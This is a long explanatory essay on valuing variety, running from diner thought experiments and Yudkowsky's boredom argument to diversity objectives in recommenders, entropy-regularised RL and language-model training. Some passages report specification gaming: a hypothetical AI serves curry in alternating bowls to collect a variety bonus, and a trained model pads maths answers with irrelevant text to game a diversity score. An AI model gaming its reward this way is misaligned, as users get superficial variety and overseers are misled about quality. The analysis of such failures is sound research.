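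The canteen should then show each diner her own ratings and let her choose for another month. A diner who had expected to tire of curry, or who remembered her mixed weeks as better than they were, would see that she had enjoyed the weeks of five curries more and would order curry more often. Nadia, who wants variety for its own sake, would keep ordering soup even after seeing the same ratings.

The memory motive is harder to exclude, since someone who likes a varied week is probably also glad to remember one. One solution is to use sequences as short as those in the third song experiment, in which people did not remember varied sequences more fondly. If people still chose variety, they would not be getting a better memory from it. The order of the dishes might also help. According to Xing's notes, people remember varied sequences especially fondly if they end well, so someone choosing for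 the memory should save her favourite for last, while Nadia would have no particular reason to.

Finally, the experiment has to separate a liking for variety from a need for stimulation. FactorDaily's *While habits try to stick to you* describes an experiment on crisp brands that tested something close to this. One group had no extra stimulation. The other groups were offered drinks that changed from day to day, either slightly (from colas to lemon-lime drinks) or more noticeably (from colas to fruit juices). The group without extra stimulation was more likely to switch crisps. The others seem to have got some of the change they wanted from their drinks.

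This result has two possible explanations. The drinkers might have wanted stimulation, and the change of drink provided enough of it, or they might have wanted some variety in their day and not minded which part of it varied. As with the sleepy shoppers, coffee could help to distinguish the two. An experimenter could give one group a strong coffee every day and another a different drink every day. If only the changing drinks reduced switching, people probably wanted variety, though not specifically in crisps.

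Asking a diner why she orders the soup becomes useful once she has passed all of these tests. On its own, her answer would be unreliable, because many different motives could lie behind "I felt like a change". But the tests would have excluded most of those motives, so if she can give no further reason for wanting both dishes in her week, we have good grounds to believe her.

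## What an AI with each kind of objective does once tastes are known

An AI that plans people's dinners can treat Ruth and Nadia alike while it is unsure what either will want. Once it knows their tastes, how it treats them depends on the objective its designers gave it.

The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) that an agent with no liking for novelty would stop seeking it at about the point when its tastes were known. He thought this would be a disaster. He listed boredom with sympathy and consciousness among a few human qualities, and held that losing any one of them would destroy most of the expected value of the future.

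### Yudkowsky's argument

The argument starts from the idea that boredom evolved because it made our ancestors explore, which was useful to them. People inherited the feeling without the reason for it, so they now want novelty for its own sake. Yudkowsky compares this to sex, which people enjoy even when they use birth control.

Yudkowsky then considers an agent without this feeling. Every agent has to divide its time between exploring and using the best option it knows, but he thinks the human way of exploring, which involves boredom, is not the only one. His example is a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. At first it devotes many resources to finding better ways to gather materials and make paperclips. As the search turns up fewer improvements, it moves its resources into production and uses the best method it has found over and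 over. It never tires of the method, because nothing in its goal counts against repetition.

Finally, he imagines a civilisation of aliens who lack our kind of boredom. They might all spend their lives playing the most exciting level of the most exciting video game they have ever found, perhaps while machines without feelings look for a better one. If he is right, anyone who wants an AI to act on human values has to deliberately include a liking for novelty, because it won't appear as a by-product of intelligence.

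The weakest step is the claim that people want novelty for its own sake. In the song experiments, people chose variety even though they enjoyed it less, but some may have misjudged what they would enjoy. Evolution could also have got our ancestors to explore by making repeated things less pleasant, without giving them a liking for variety.

The value Yudkowsky describes is also different from Nadia's. He counts something as novel, roughly, if a person can still learn from it. Nadia has nothing left to learn from curry or soup, so by this definition her week contains no novelty. Yudkowsky's novelty seeker wants to keep learning and needs variety to do it, more like Tess on her last evening in town, who orders the stew to find out what it's like. An AI built to provide this kind of novelty would keep bringing Nadia new dishes and would have no reason to bring back the soup.

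### Learning what one diner likes

To see how learning affects the two kinds of objective, suppose that an AI cooks dinner for Omar every evening this year. Omar wants the same dish every time, but the AI doesn't know which. It thinks there is a 0.6 probability that his tastes always match Ruth's in her curry mood, when curry is worth 10 and soup 3. Otherwise, they always match hers in her soup mood, when soup is worth 9 and curry 2. The AI can ask Omar's friends, each of whom names the right dish four times out of five.

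If the AI's objective is just to give Omar what he likes, it should stock soup as well as curry. As with Ruth's menu, the expected gain is 7 times the probability that he wants soup.

Now suppose that the AI has to fix the schedule in advance, and that its designers have added a simple variety term to its objective, a bonus b for each evening when the dish differs from the night before. Before the AI asks anyone, curry has an expected value of 6.8 and soup 5.4. Alternating them averages 6.1 + b per evening, so it beats curry every evening when b is more than 0.7. This threshold is half the gap between the dishes because each soup evening adds two bonuses, one for the change to soup and one for the change back. Once the AI is certain that Omar wants curry, alternating averages 6.5 + b and repeating curry is worth 10, so alternating is better only when b is more than 3.5.

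The table shows what happens in between, if every friend the AI asks says "curry".

| Friends asked | Probability that Omar wants curry | Gain per evening from stocking soup | Bonus needed for alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 2.80 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 3.22 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 3.43 |
| Certain | 1 | 0 | 3.50 |

The value of the soup approaches zero, as Yudkowsky's argument implies. If keeping soup in stock reduces the value of each evening by 0.1, an AI with no variety term stops stocking it after the third friend.

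A fixed variety term may not produce lasting variety either. With b = 2, the AI alternates at first but stops as soon as it has heard from one friend. Until then, the two dishes look nearly equal, so a small bonus is enough to make it switch. Once it knows more, the difference between them is too large for the bonus to outweigh. A designer who set the bonus by watching the system in its first week would see a mixture of dishes that would then disappear. With b = 4, the AI would alternate for the whole year, however sure it became that Omar wanted curry.

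It may be right for the mixture to disappear. If a change of dish is worth 2 to a diner, two changes are worth 4, and she shouldn't give up 7 to get them. The bonus should match what a change is worth to her, so it is a mistake to choose it for the amount of variety it produces before the AI knows her tastes.

A constant bonus is also a crude model of Nadia. Once tastes are known, it leads to no soup if it is below 3.5 and soup every other evening if it is above. A bonus that shrinks with each extra soup would fit her better. Suppose the variety bonus is 10 for the first soup in a week, 8 for the second and 5 for the third. Each soup reduces her enjoyment by 7, so she should have two.

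An AI that knows someone's tastes and only tries to give her enjoyable dinners will still vary them whenever the most enjoyable dish changes. If it had learned to predict Ruth's moods, it would serve her soup on about two evenings in five, even with no variety term in its objective. It would do something similar for a diner who gets tired of curry and enjoys it again after a break. Yudkowsky's aliens are stuck on one level only because it never stops being exciting for them.

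This protection would fail if the AI could change the diner. A harmless pill that restored a satiated person's appetite for curry, taken daily, would let her eat curry for the rest of her life and miss nothing she wanted. It would do nothing for Nadia, because her appetite for curry was never the problem. One commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* expected people to learn to switch off boredom at about the time they had experienced enough to find everything boring. That would solve the problem for people whose boredom is only satiation, but it would remove something that people like Nadia value.

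### People who are happy to repeat

Several commenters on the post objected to the argument. The economist Robin Hanson (*All of Robin_Hanson2's Comments + Replies*) asked whether Yudkowsky had described the human concept of boredom or only his own. He pointed out that quite a few people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, as long as it brings them money and status. He thought that when such people do want novelty, such as a new car every year, they want it as a sign of status and not to learn anything.

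One reply was to ask whether these people also eat the same food every day and watch the same film on every cinema trip. They surely don't, but this doesn't show that they value novelty. Ruth varies her dinners too, but she would eat curry every day if she always felt like it.

Another reply is that people value novelty when they think about their lives in the abstract, even if they don't act on it from day to day. This is a better answer, but it relies on a kind of judgment that people seem to get wrong. The students in Read and Loewenstein's study planned more variety for the coming weeks than they wanted when the time came. Someone who says she would hate a repetitive life may be making the same mistake on a larger scale.

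Hanson's objection affects what we should conclude for an AI that serves people, but not the claim about the paperclip maximiser, which would repeat itself whatever people are like. If some people want novelty for its own sake, some want it for status and some hardly want it at all, then no single variety term is right for everyone. Another commenter pointed out that some people have a lot of fun playing the racing game Mario Kart thousands of times, and that an AI would waste resources by insisting on giving them an endless series of new and more complex games.

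If a person seeks variety for status, her demand for it is instrumental, but learning her tastes won't end it. She will keep needing new cars, for example, as long as other people notice them.

### Whether exploration ever runs out

Tim Tyler, another commenter on *In Praise of Boredom*, objected that boredom is useful to any agent that searches efficiently. An agent that keeps sampling the same region learns little, so it should move on. In his view, the paperclip maximiser stops exploring only because Yudkowsky chose an example in which it has exhausted the search. In a mostly unexplored world, an agent that doesn't value novelty would behave as if it were bored. Yudkowsky later responded in an interview that the ideal balance of exploring and exploiting leads to a future we would find worthless. Tyler complained that Yudkowsky gave little argument for this.

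The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley had argued that search processes which pursue novelty can do better than ones which pursue an objective. *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform* asked whether agents with stable goals would therefore lose out to novelty seekers. Someone replied that there was no conflict, because learning makes an agent more powerful, so novelty is useful for nearly any goal. They added that Lehman and Stanley's argument concerned search processes that can't plan ahead, whereas an agent that can plan will seek novelty when it expects to benefit.

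How long trying new dishes remains worthwhile depends on what is left to find. Suppose a town has an endless supply of dishes, an untried dish is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 10, and the best one a diner has found is worth 9. Trying a new dish gives her 4 less on average this evening. It has a one in ten chance of being better than 9, and if it is, it is better by 0.5 on average, so trying it adds an average of 0.05 to each later evening. She should try it only if she has more than 80 evenings left after this one. Once her best dish is worth 9.9, she needs more than 9,800 evenings, or about 27 years.

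Finding a dish above 9.9 takes about a hundred trials on average. Even with 27 years ahead of her, she would spend only about a hundred evenings exploring and then eat the same dish every evening after that. There would always be other dishes left, but they would hardly ever be worth trying.

Tyler's case is stronger if dish quality has no upper limit. If each extra point of quality makes a dish about 2.7 times rarer, the diner with the same 27 years would explore on about one evening in eight. That share still falls as the time ahead gets longer, though very slowly. Exploration would also restart whenever the world changed, for example when new ingredients arrived.

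So Tyler is right that an agent with no liking for novelty might go on exploring for a very long time. But this doesn't help Nadia, because the agent explores whatever serves its goal. An AI that wants Omar to have the best possible curry might run thousands of experiments with spices and cooking times. If it can judge the results without serving them, Omar will get a slightly better curry every few months and never see the variety. The paperclip maximiser could also spend centuries on difficult problems in metallurgy and mathematics without making anybody's life more interesting.

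The same distinction applies to curiosity. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on AI risk, considers whether a smart AI without curiosity would add the emotion to itself. *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* describes a third possibility besides adding the emotion and having no interest in learning. An AI that wants to achieve difficult things has to notice surprises and investigate them until it understands, but it can do this because understanding is useful, without taking any pleasure in it.

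This is a good answer to the claim that intelligence automatically brings boredom. It doesn't show that the AI should feel boredom as humans do, which would be a different goal. An AI can bring Nadia her soup without getting tired of cooking curry, as long as its objective includes her liking for variety.

### Two ways to get it wrong

A designer can leave out a value people have or include one they don't. Suppose the AI is now certain how much Omar and Nadia enjoy each dish. Both would rate curry at 10 and soup at 3 on any evening. Omar cares only about this enjoyment, but Nadia also values each change of dish at an extra 5.

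Nadia and Omar each value a week of five curries at 50. The order curry, soup, curry, soup, curry gives each of them 36 in enjoyment. Nadia also values each of its four changes at 5, so the mixed week is worth 56 to her and 36 to Omar. An AI with no variety term gives Nadia five curries, which leaves her 6 worse off each week than the mixed order would. An AI with a bonus of 5 per change for everyone gives Omar the mixed order, which leaves him 14 worse off than five curries would.

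With these numbers, including a false variety term does more harm than leaving out a real value for variety, but this depends on how much variety is worth to those who like it. If each change were worth 14 to Nadia, the mixed week would be worth 92 to her, and leaving out that value would leave her 42 worse off.

Suppose the AI can't find out which kind of diner it is serving. Let q be the probability that she values each change at v, and suppose that otherwise she doesn't value change at all. The mixed week is then worth 36 + 4qv on average, which is more than 50 when qv is more than 3.5. If v is 5, the AI should serve the mixed week only if it is more than 70 percent sure that she likes variety. If v is 14, the threshold is 25 percent. An AI that can't learn any more about whether a diner likes variety therefore acts as if it had a fixed variety term of qv.

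The errors also differ in how easy they are to notice. Omar can send the soup back, but Nadia can't order soup if the kitchen has stopped stocking it. Her record then shows only curry, which the AI takes as further evidence that she wants curry. The false term can also go unnoticed. If Omar is too polite to complain, he will eat his soup on Tuesday and Thursday, and an AI that learns from what people eat may conclude that he likes variety.

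### Three designs

The simplest design adds a variety term to the AI's objective. The term keeps working when the AI has nothing left to learn, and it doesn't rely on the AI discovering a subtle preference that people have trouble describing. If Yudkowsky is right that nearly everyone wants novelty for its own sake, that is a strong argument for including it. But the designer has to set the term's size correctly and decide what counts as a change, and people like Omar have to put up with the result.

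In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell instead proposed that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, but that it should start out uncertain what they are and learn about them from human behaviour. He wants this uncertainty largely for safety, since a machine that may be wrong about what we want has a reason to let us correct it or switch it off. In the kitchen, this design suits Omar, who gets his curry, and Ruth, whose moods the AI learns to predict.

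Whether the AI serves Nadia well depends on which preferences it considers possible. Suppose it assumes that the value of a week is the sum of the values of its dinners, and each evening asks her which dish she would prefer if she ignored the rest of the week. She truthfully answers "curry" every time, and each answer makes the AI more confident in its mistaken conclusion that she wants curry every night. A commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* suggested assigning utility to a whole history, such as strawberries on Tuesday, blueberries on Wednesday and bananas on Thursday, instead of to strawberries. An AI that considered preferences of this kind could discover Nadia's by offering her a choice between whole weeks.

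The AI would also have a reason to experiment. Suppose it thinks a diner is equally likely to value every change at 5 or at nothing. If it can't learn more, it should serve curry every evening. But if it could learn from one mixed week which kind of diner she is, it would on average lose 4 that week and gain 3 in every later week, so the experiment is worthwhile if she is staying for at least three weeks. Some of the variety the AI serves would then be a way of finding out whether she likes variety.

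Another weakness of learning from behaviour is that people sometimes choose variety by mistake. An AI that learned from orders placed a week ahead would conclude that many of Read and Loewenstein's students liked variety more than they did. An AI that learned only from ratings of each dinner would underestimate how much Nadia likes variety, because she gives the soup a lower rating every time.

A third design combines the two approaches, which can go wrong if the designer simply adds a fixed bonus to what the AI has learned. Suppose a diner values each change at 2. Her mixed week is then worth 44, which is 6 less than five curries. If the designer has also built in a bonus of 2 per change for everyone, the AI counts each change as 4 and gives her the mixed week anyway.

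The designer can avoid counting variety twice by treating the term as the AI's first guess about what a change is worth to a person, which the AI corrects as it learns about her. But misleading evidence can also remove that guess. A fixed term doesn't respond to evidence, so it would still protect Nadia if the AI misread her, and it would still annoy Omar if the AI read him correctly. The choice between a fixed term and a correctable one therefore depends on whether we trust the designer's estimate of human values more than the AI's ability to learn them.

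### What counts as the same thing

All these designs need a way to tell a change from a repeat. In Yudkowsky's example, playing the same level of Super Mario Brothers until the end of time is boring, even if the pixels have slightly different colours each time. A variety term that compared pixels would count every game as new.

An AI can exploit a poor definition of variety. If the bonus depends on the name and appearance of the dish, the AI could serve curry every evening, alternating between a red bowl and a blue bowl. This is worth 10 + b per evening, which beats both real alternation and plain repetition whatever the size of the bonus. Pattanaik and Xu's way of counting options has the same problem, because it counts trivially different items on a menu as separate options.

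Scaling the bonus b by how different two dishes are only partly solves the problem. Suppose that soup scores 1 for its difference from curry and a curry with extra cumin scores 0.1, and that the diner rates the extra-cumin curry at 9.8 instead of 10. Alternating the two curries averages 9.9 + 0.1b, compared with 6.5 + b for alternating curry and soup. For any b between 1 and about 3.8, the AI will alternate the two curries. That suits someone who likes small changes, but Nadia would see a week of curry.

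A definition of sameness can also be too broad. If every dinner counts as the same because it is a dinner, the AI might replace Thursday's meal with something that isn't a meal. Yudkowsky's examples are breathing, which we do constantly but don't want to get bored with, and thinking. He imagines a conscious chess program that enjoys its games until it can watch its own code run and sees the same routines in every game. He proposes that we shouldn't get bored with the lowest levels, such as breathing, or with the highest, such as changing our beliefs in response to evidence. We should seek novelty in between, where there is still something to learn.

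This explains the recoloured game well, because the player learns nothing from the new colours. It is harder to apply to people who appear to do the same thing repeatedly. One commenter said that football players practising their kicks are learning all the time, though they wouldn't call it that. Another notices something new each time they rewatch the same horror films, and suggested that devoted Mario Kart players might do the same. A third replied that calling a repeat viewing novelty stretches the word too far from its ordinary meaning.

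The objection is fair, because if anything a person enjoys repeating must contain something new to her, the theory can no longer be wrong, and an AI can't use it to decide what to serve. The AI would need a separate measure of how much she was learning, not how much it was learning itself, since it may have known everything about the film before she first saw it.

The AI can test similarity more directly for satiation, where two things are similar if having one reduces a person's appetite for the other, as with McAlister's colas. It could serve the curry with extra cumin and see whether the diner's enjoyment of ordinary curry recovers as it does after soup.

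That test doesn't work for Nadia, because her enjoyment of curry doesn't fall. Yudkowsky's aliens show how much the standard for what counts as a change could vary. Some notice such fine differences that a new shade of pixel is enough for them. Others get bored so easily that they never play a game long enough to get good at it. Two people at the same table could differ in this way without either being mistaken. To find out what counts as a change for Nadia, the AI could offer her the curry with extra cumin on an evening when she would normally order soup, and see whether she still asks for the soup.

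## Diversity in recommender systems and language models

Designers of film recommenders and chatbots already have to choose between these kinds of objective. Suppose a streaming service has room to suggest two films to Mia, who will watch one this evening. The service estimates that she wants an action film with probability 0.7 and a drama with probability 0.3. She likes each film in the genre she wants with probability 0.8 and never likes films in the other genre.

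Two action films please Mia only if she wants action and likes at least one of them, which has a probability of 0.7 × (1 − 0.2²) = 0.672. One film of each genre pleases her with a probability of 0.8, because one is always in the genre she wants. So the service should suggest one of each, even though she is more than twice as likely to want action and may not care about variety.

The service included the drama only in case she wanted it, like the soup on Ruth's menu, so it drops the drama once it is confident enough that she wants action. If she wants action with probability p, two action films please her with probability 0.96p, which is more than 0.8 once p is above about 83 percent.

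### Diversity as a result of accuracy

Designers of recommender systems often measure accuracy by how many of the suggested items a person would like. By this measure, two action films are better for Mia than one of each, because she would like an average of 2 × 0.56 = 1.12 films instead of 0.56 + 0.24 = 0.8. A service that uses this measure will show her only action films, and its designers may conclude that diversity reduces accuracy.

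Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations*, argue that much of the conflict between accuracy and diversity comes from how lists are scored. A person can watch only one film in an evening, so a list is worth as much to her as the best film on it. Each further film of the same genre adds less than the one before, and at some point a film of another genre adds more. They prove that if people use only a few of the items, long lists should be diverse in most of the settings they consider. The best list often contains only one type of item if people use all of them.

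The right mixture depends on how much the items differ in quality. The Netflix researcher Harald Steck proposed that someone who watches romance 70 percent of the time and action 30 percent should get recommendations in the same proportions. Peng and colleagues show that these proportions are best if the films' values follow an exponential distribution, in which better films are always possible but get steadily rarer. With ten places to fill, the seventh romance film adds 0.7/7 = 0.1 times the value of an average film, and the third action film adds 0.3/3 = 0.1, so the best split is seven romance films and three action films.

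Mia either likes a film or doesn't, and a list of ten for her should contain five films from each genre. After five action films, she is very unlikely to want action and dislike all of them, so a sixth adds almost nothing. If instead a few films are far better than the rest, it is worth continuing to search within the likelier genre. In one such case, about 84 percent of a long list should be romance.

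Their most surprising result is that a large shop should stock more kinds of a product when each kind satisfies a smaller share of the people who want it. More shoppers want milk than ice cream, but supermarkets give ice cream more space. If a given milk satisfies 80 percent of the people who want milk, and a given ice cream satisfies only 20 percent of the people who want ice cream, a large shop should stock about seven times as many kinds of ice cream as milk. In the model, this ratio doesn't depend on how many people want each product.

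None of these people has a taste for variety. Peng and colleagues left it out to show that diversity can follow from accuracy alone, and they accept that there are other reasons for diversity. The omission matters if Mia watches both films over a weekend. If she wants the same genre throughout, the service should count the films she would like and suggest two action films. Someone like Nadia would prefer one film of each genre, but nothing in the model would lead the service to offer that.

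### Adding a diversity score

Many designers instead add a separate score for diversity. Suppose the service scores a list by the number of films Mia is expected to enjoy, and adds 0.53 if the two films belong to different genres. The mixed list then scores 1.33 and two action films score 1.6p, so the drama again disappears when p is above about 83 percent. We therefore couldn't work out which objective the service had from a record of what it showed Mia.

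The two designs behave differently when the catalogue changes. Suppose the service moves to a catalogue in which she likes only half the films of the genre she wants. If it maximises the chance of one good film, it should now drop the drama when p passes two thirds. With the score of 0.53, it will show her a drama even when she is certain to want action, because the second action film would add only 0.5. A designer who had chosen the score to match the first catalogue would have to choose a new one for the second.

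Peng and colleagues cite several studies as evidence that users prefer diverse recommendations. That preference could justify either design, because a person who wants one good film and a person who likes variety would both prefer a mixed list.

A diversity score also needs a definition of diversity. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested two definitions by training a language model to recommend a city to visit and then asking it 100 times. Without a diversity score, the model kept recommending the same city. With a score based on the average difference between pairs of answers, it mostly recommended two cities. This score is high when half of the answers name one city and half name a very different one, even though a traveller who asks many times learns of only two places. A score based on how much of the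 space of possible answers the responses cover together produced the widest range of cities.

### Rewarding random choice

Another way to get variety is to reward a program for acting randomly. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Its policy is the probability with which it takes each action. If it can observe everything relevant about its situation, there is always a best policy that involves no randomness. Entropy-regularised reinforcement learning changes this by adding a term to the objective:

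expected reward + w × H, where H = −Σ π(a) log π(a).

Here π(a) is the probability of action a and w is the weight on randomness. H is the entropy of the policy, which is zero if the program always does the same thing and highest if it chooses every action equally often. For a single choice, the best policy takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(r(a)/w), where r(a) is the reward for that action.

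Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, give an example with two actions, worth 2 and 1. If the entropy term has a weight of 1, the program should take the better action about 73 percent of the time. Its average reward is 1.73, less than the 2 from always taking the better action, but the entropy term adds 0.58, for a total of 2.31.

This looks like an intrinsic reward for variety, because the program keeps choosing randomly even when it has the exact value of each action. If it chose dinners for Omar, who values curry at 10 and soup at 3, it would serve soup about once in 1,100 evenings with w = 1 and about one evening in five with w = 5. It wouldn't suit Nadia much better. Even if w were high enough for the program to serve soup on 40 percent of evenings, she would get exactly two soups in only about a third of weeks, because the program chooses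 each dinner independently.

But Eysenbach and Levine show that the same formula can describe hedging. Suppose a cookie is in the left jar with probability 0.8 and the right jar with probability 0.2, and an agent looks in one jar at a time until it finds the cookie. If it always looks on the left, it will never find a cookie that is on the right. If it looks in each jar with a fixed probability, the expected number of attempts is 0.8/π(left) + 0.2/π(right). The best probabilities are proportional to the square roots of 0.8 and 0.2, so it should look on the left two thirds of the time, which takes 1.8 attempts on average. An entropy-regularised agent chooses exactly these probabilities if w is 1 and the reward for each jar is half the logarithm of the probability that the cookie is in it.

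They also prove that the formula gives the best policy against an opponent who picks the rewards from a certain set. In the example with two actions, the opponent chooses probabilities q(a) that add up to 1, and raises the reward for each action by −log q(a). An agent that always takes the first action is guaranteed only 2, because the opponent can set q to 1 for that action and add nothing to its reward. If the agent takes the first action 73 percent of the time, its average reward is at least 2.31 whatever the opponent does. Acting randomly therefore protects the agent when it doesn't know which action the opponent has made more valuable.

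The cookie example depends on an agent that can't remember where it has looked. An agent with a memory would look on the left, then on the right, and need only 1.2 attempts on average. This seriously limits the examples that Eysenbach and Levine use to motivate the result, such as a physician who tries one treatment after another, since physicians keep notes. The second result is also limited, because the opponent can choose only certain rewards. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021) extends it to any set of reward functions, but finding the reward that gives an exact solution requires already knowing the best policy.

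The two readings have different consequences once the agent learns what it is looking for. In the hedging version, if the agent sees the cookie in the left jar, the reward for the right jar falls without limit and the agent stops looking there. A designer who wants randomness for its own sake would leave the rewards and the entropy term unchanged. So whether an entropy term is intrinsic or instrumental depends on whether the designer updates the rewards, or reduces w, as the uncertainty goes away.

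### Starting from uncertainty about the reward

In *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) argue for building uncertainty about the reward directly into the objective. They object that an entropy term gives some probability to every action, however bad, and that a diversity bonus can favour a program with worse but more varied answers. Their method starts with several possible reward functions, each with a probability. During training, the program draws a few answers at random, and its score under each reward function is that of the best answer in the group.

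This is close to the objective that gave Mia her drama. If any film of the right genre would please her, and the program draws two films independently, the best policy is to pick action 70 percent of the time. With three draws it is about 60 percent. If the service were certain that she wanted action, the program would always pick it. With two draws at 70 percent, both films have the same genre 58 percent of the time, and the pair pleases her only 79 percent of the time. A service that deliberately picked one film of each genre would always please her. Randomness substitutes here for planning the list, much as it substituted for memory in the search for the cookie.

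GX-Chen and colleagues used a new method to train a small language model on mathematics problems with eight judges. Only six, three or one of the judges had the right answer, depending on the version of the experiment, and the model had no information about which. It performed better with these unreliable judges than models trained in the standard way did. In another experiment, four reward functions each rewarded correct answers of a different length. Standard training produced answers mostly between 400 and 1,600 characters, while the new method covered all four length ranges without losing accuracy.

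In both experiments, diversity is meant to hedge against uncertainty about what users want, but in the second the designers chose the four lengths themselves. Someone who simply likes varied answers could use the same method to get them by assuming that users differ more than they do. The diversity is therefore instrumental only to the extent that the method's estimate of what users want is accurate.

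### Whether language models all give the same answers

Language models often give similar answers to the same request, which shows why designers want these methods. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot. They had more than 70 models each answer 100 of these requests 50 times. They converted the answers into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. In 79 percent of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8.

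Different models also gave similar answers. When Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most answered that time is a river. Two models from the same company wrote the same motto for a social media page about success.

They give two reasons for concern. First, people who keep reading similar answers may start to think alike. This reason comes closer to treating diversity as an end, since it applies even if every user is happy with her answer, though the end might really be human creativity. Second, users differ. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each pair of answers, and the judges often disagreed about which was better. A model that always gives the same answer will therefore disappoint some users.

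Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, doubt that a similarity above 0.8 shows that answers contain the same idea. Jiang and colleagues had given the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is between 0.1 and 0.2, only as a reference for the scale. Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them were above 0.8.

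Some of the effect remains after this comparison. Even with a sampling method meant to increase diversity, 61 percent of the pairs in the original study were above 0.8, two to three times as many as in the comparison. The river metaphor was also as common as it had seemed, appearing in 90 percent of the 2,150 answers that Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed from the original study and in 81 percent of 750 answers from newer models.

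But nobody has measured how varied people's answers to the same requests would be. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, so people may be as repetitive as the models. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect people's answers online, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found that users can get more variety by asking for it. Telling a model that it was a poet known for startling imagery more than tripled one measure of the spread of its answers. Among answers with an identifiable idea, the share with the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent. But the number of different ideas didn't rise significantly, and they didn't test whether the answers were as good.

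This weakens the case for changing how companies train models, at least for users who know they want something unusual, because they can ask for other answers. It weakens the case less for users who don't know that other answers exist, and Jiang and colleagues want changes in training partly so that diversity doesn't depend on what users do.

### Training with a diversity reward

In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reward a model for diverse answers during training. The model writes several answers to each request, and a second program judges which of them mean the same thing. An answer's diversity score is the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning. If two of four jokes about programming use the same pun, each of those two scores 2/3 and the others score 1. Li and colleagues multiply this score by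 a quality score, so a bad answer gets little reward however original it is.

Before this training, one model gave an average of 5.28 distinct answers on a test of novelty. Training it for quality alone reduced this to 2.08, while training it with the combined reward raised it slightly to 5.49. On a quality benchmark judged by another model, its win rate rose from 32 percent to 49 percent with quality training and 55 percent with the combined reward. Li and colleagues think the diversity reward helped the model find better answers by making it explore more during training. If so, diversity was partly a means to quality, although their reward counts it as valuable in every group of answers.

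The benchmarks may not measure every drawback of the retraining. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user asked which website to visit first for a leather wallet, and wanted one suggestion without a long explanation. The original model answered "Amazon" all four times. The retrained model suggested Fossil, Coach and, twice, Bellroy, but gave several lines of reasons each time.

A user who asks once also sees only one of these answers, so varying them doesn't give her a choice. Suppose Mia's service could suggest only one film. Always suggesting action would please her with a probability of 0.56, while suggesting action 70 percent of the time and drama otherwise would lower that probability to 0.46. Random variety helps her if she can ask again or see several answers at once. Otherwise, it helps only if there is some benefit in different users getting different answers, as Jiang and colleagues'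 worry about uniform thinking implies.

Chen and colleagues add a diversity score to quality instead of multiplying the two. They represent each answer as a vector that encodes its meaning and measure the volume that a group of vectors spans. For two answers with similarity s, the score before taking logarithms is 1 − s², which is 0.19 when s is 0.9 and 0.75 when s is 0.5. The table shows how the weight on diversity affected a model they trained to follow instructions. Diversity in the table is the share of four-word sequences that are unique across ten answers, and a separate model scored quality.

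| Weight on diversity | Diversity | Quality of one answer | Quality of the best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 5.65 | 8.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5.84 | 8.79 |
| 1.0 | 0.69 | 5.92 | 8.73 |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 5.47 | 8.56 |
| 2.0 | 0.82 | 5.42 | 8.69 |

Giving the diversity reward a small weight improved every result, but a large weight made the average answer slightly worse than training without the reward. The best of ten answers improved at every weight. This fits the purposes that Chen and colleagues mention, which include offering alternative solutions and serving users with different preferences. These are instrumental reasons for diversity, and they apply most to users who can see several answers and pick one.

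In the same paper, an entropy bonus raised diversity on instructions to 0.75 but lowered the quality of a single answer to 4.71. On school mathematics problems, the model with the bonus solved 77 percent in one attempt, about the same as without it, and the share solved at least once in ten attempts rose from 88 to 93 percent. Random variation seems to do less harm in mathematics, where any route to the correct answer is acceptable.

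Chen and colleagues also found that a model gamed the diversity score. When they judged the quality of mathematics answers only by checking the result, the model learned to give the correct answer first and then add irrelevant text, which made its answers look different from one another. They avoided this by having a separate model score the quality of the whole answer. This is harder to do for tasks where only the final result can be checked.

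Other researchers limit when a diversity reward applies. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) gives it only for answers above a quality threshold that depends on the request, and subtracts points for excessive length, the wrong language and faulty formatting. Diversity is an end in this objective, provided that quality is acceptable. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) caps the reward, gives it only for correct solutions and gradually reduces it during training. Here the purpose is clearly exploration, so the reward can fade once the model has found good ways to solve problems, just as Tess stops trying new dishes.

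Even a reward aimed at differences in meaning may not keep language models' conversations diverse. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) describes groups of models that talked to one another for 200 rounds and earned rewards for moving away from what they and the others had said. The aim was to keep the conversation diverse, with no particular users in mind. The measured diversity rose, but the paper concludes that the reward did not sustain "non-degenerate diversity", which suggests that the added variety was superficial.
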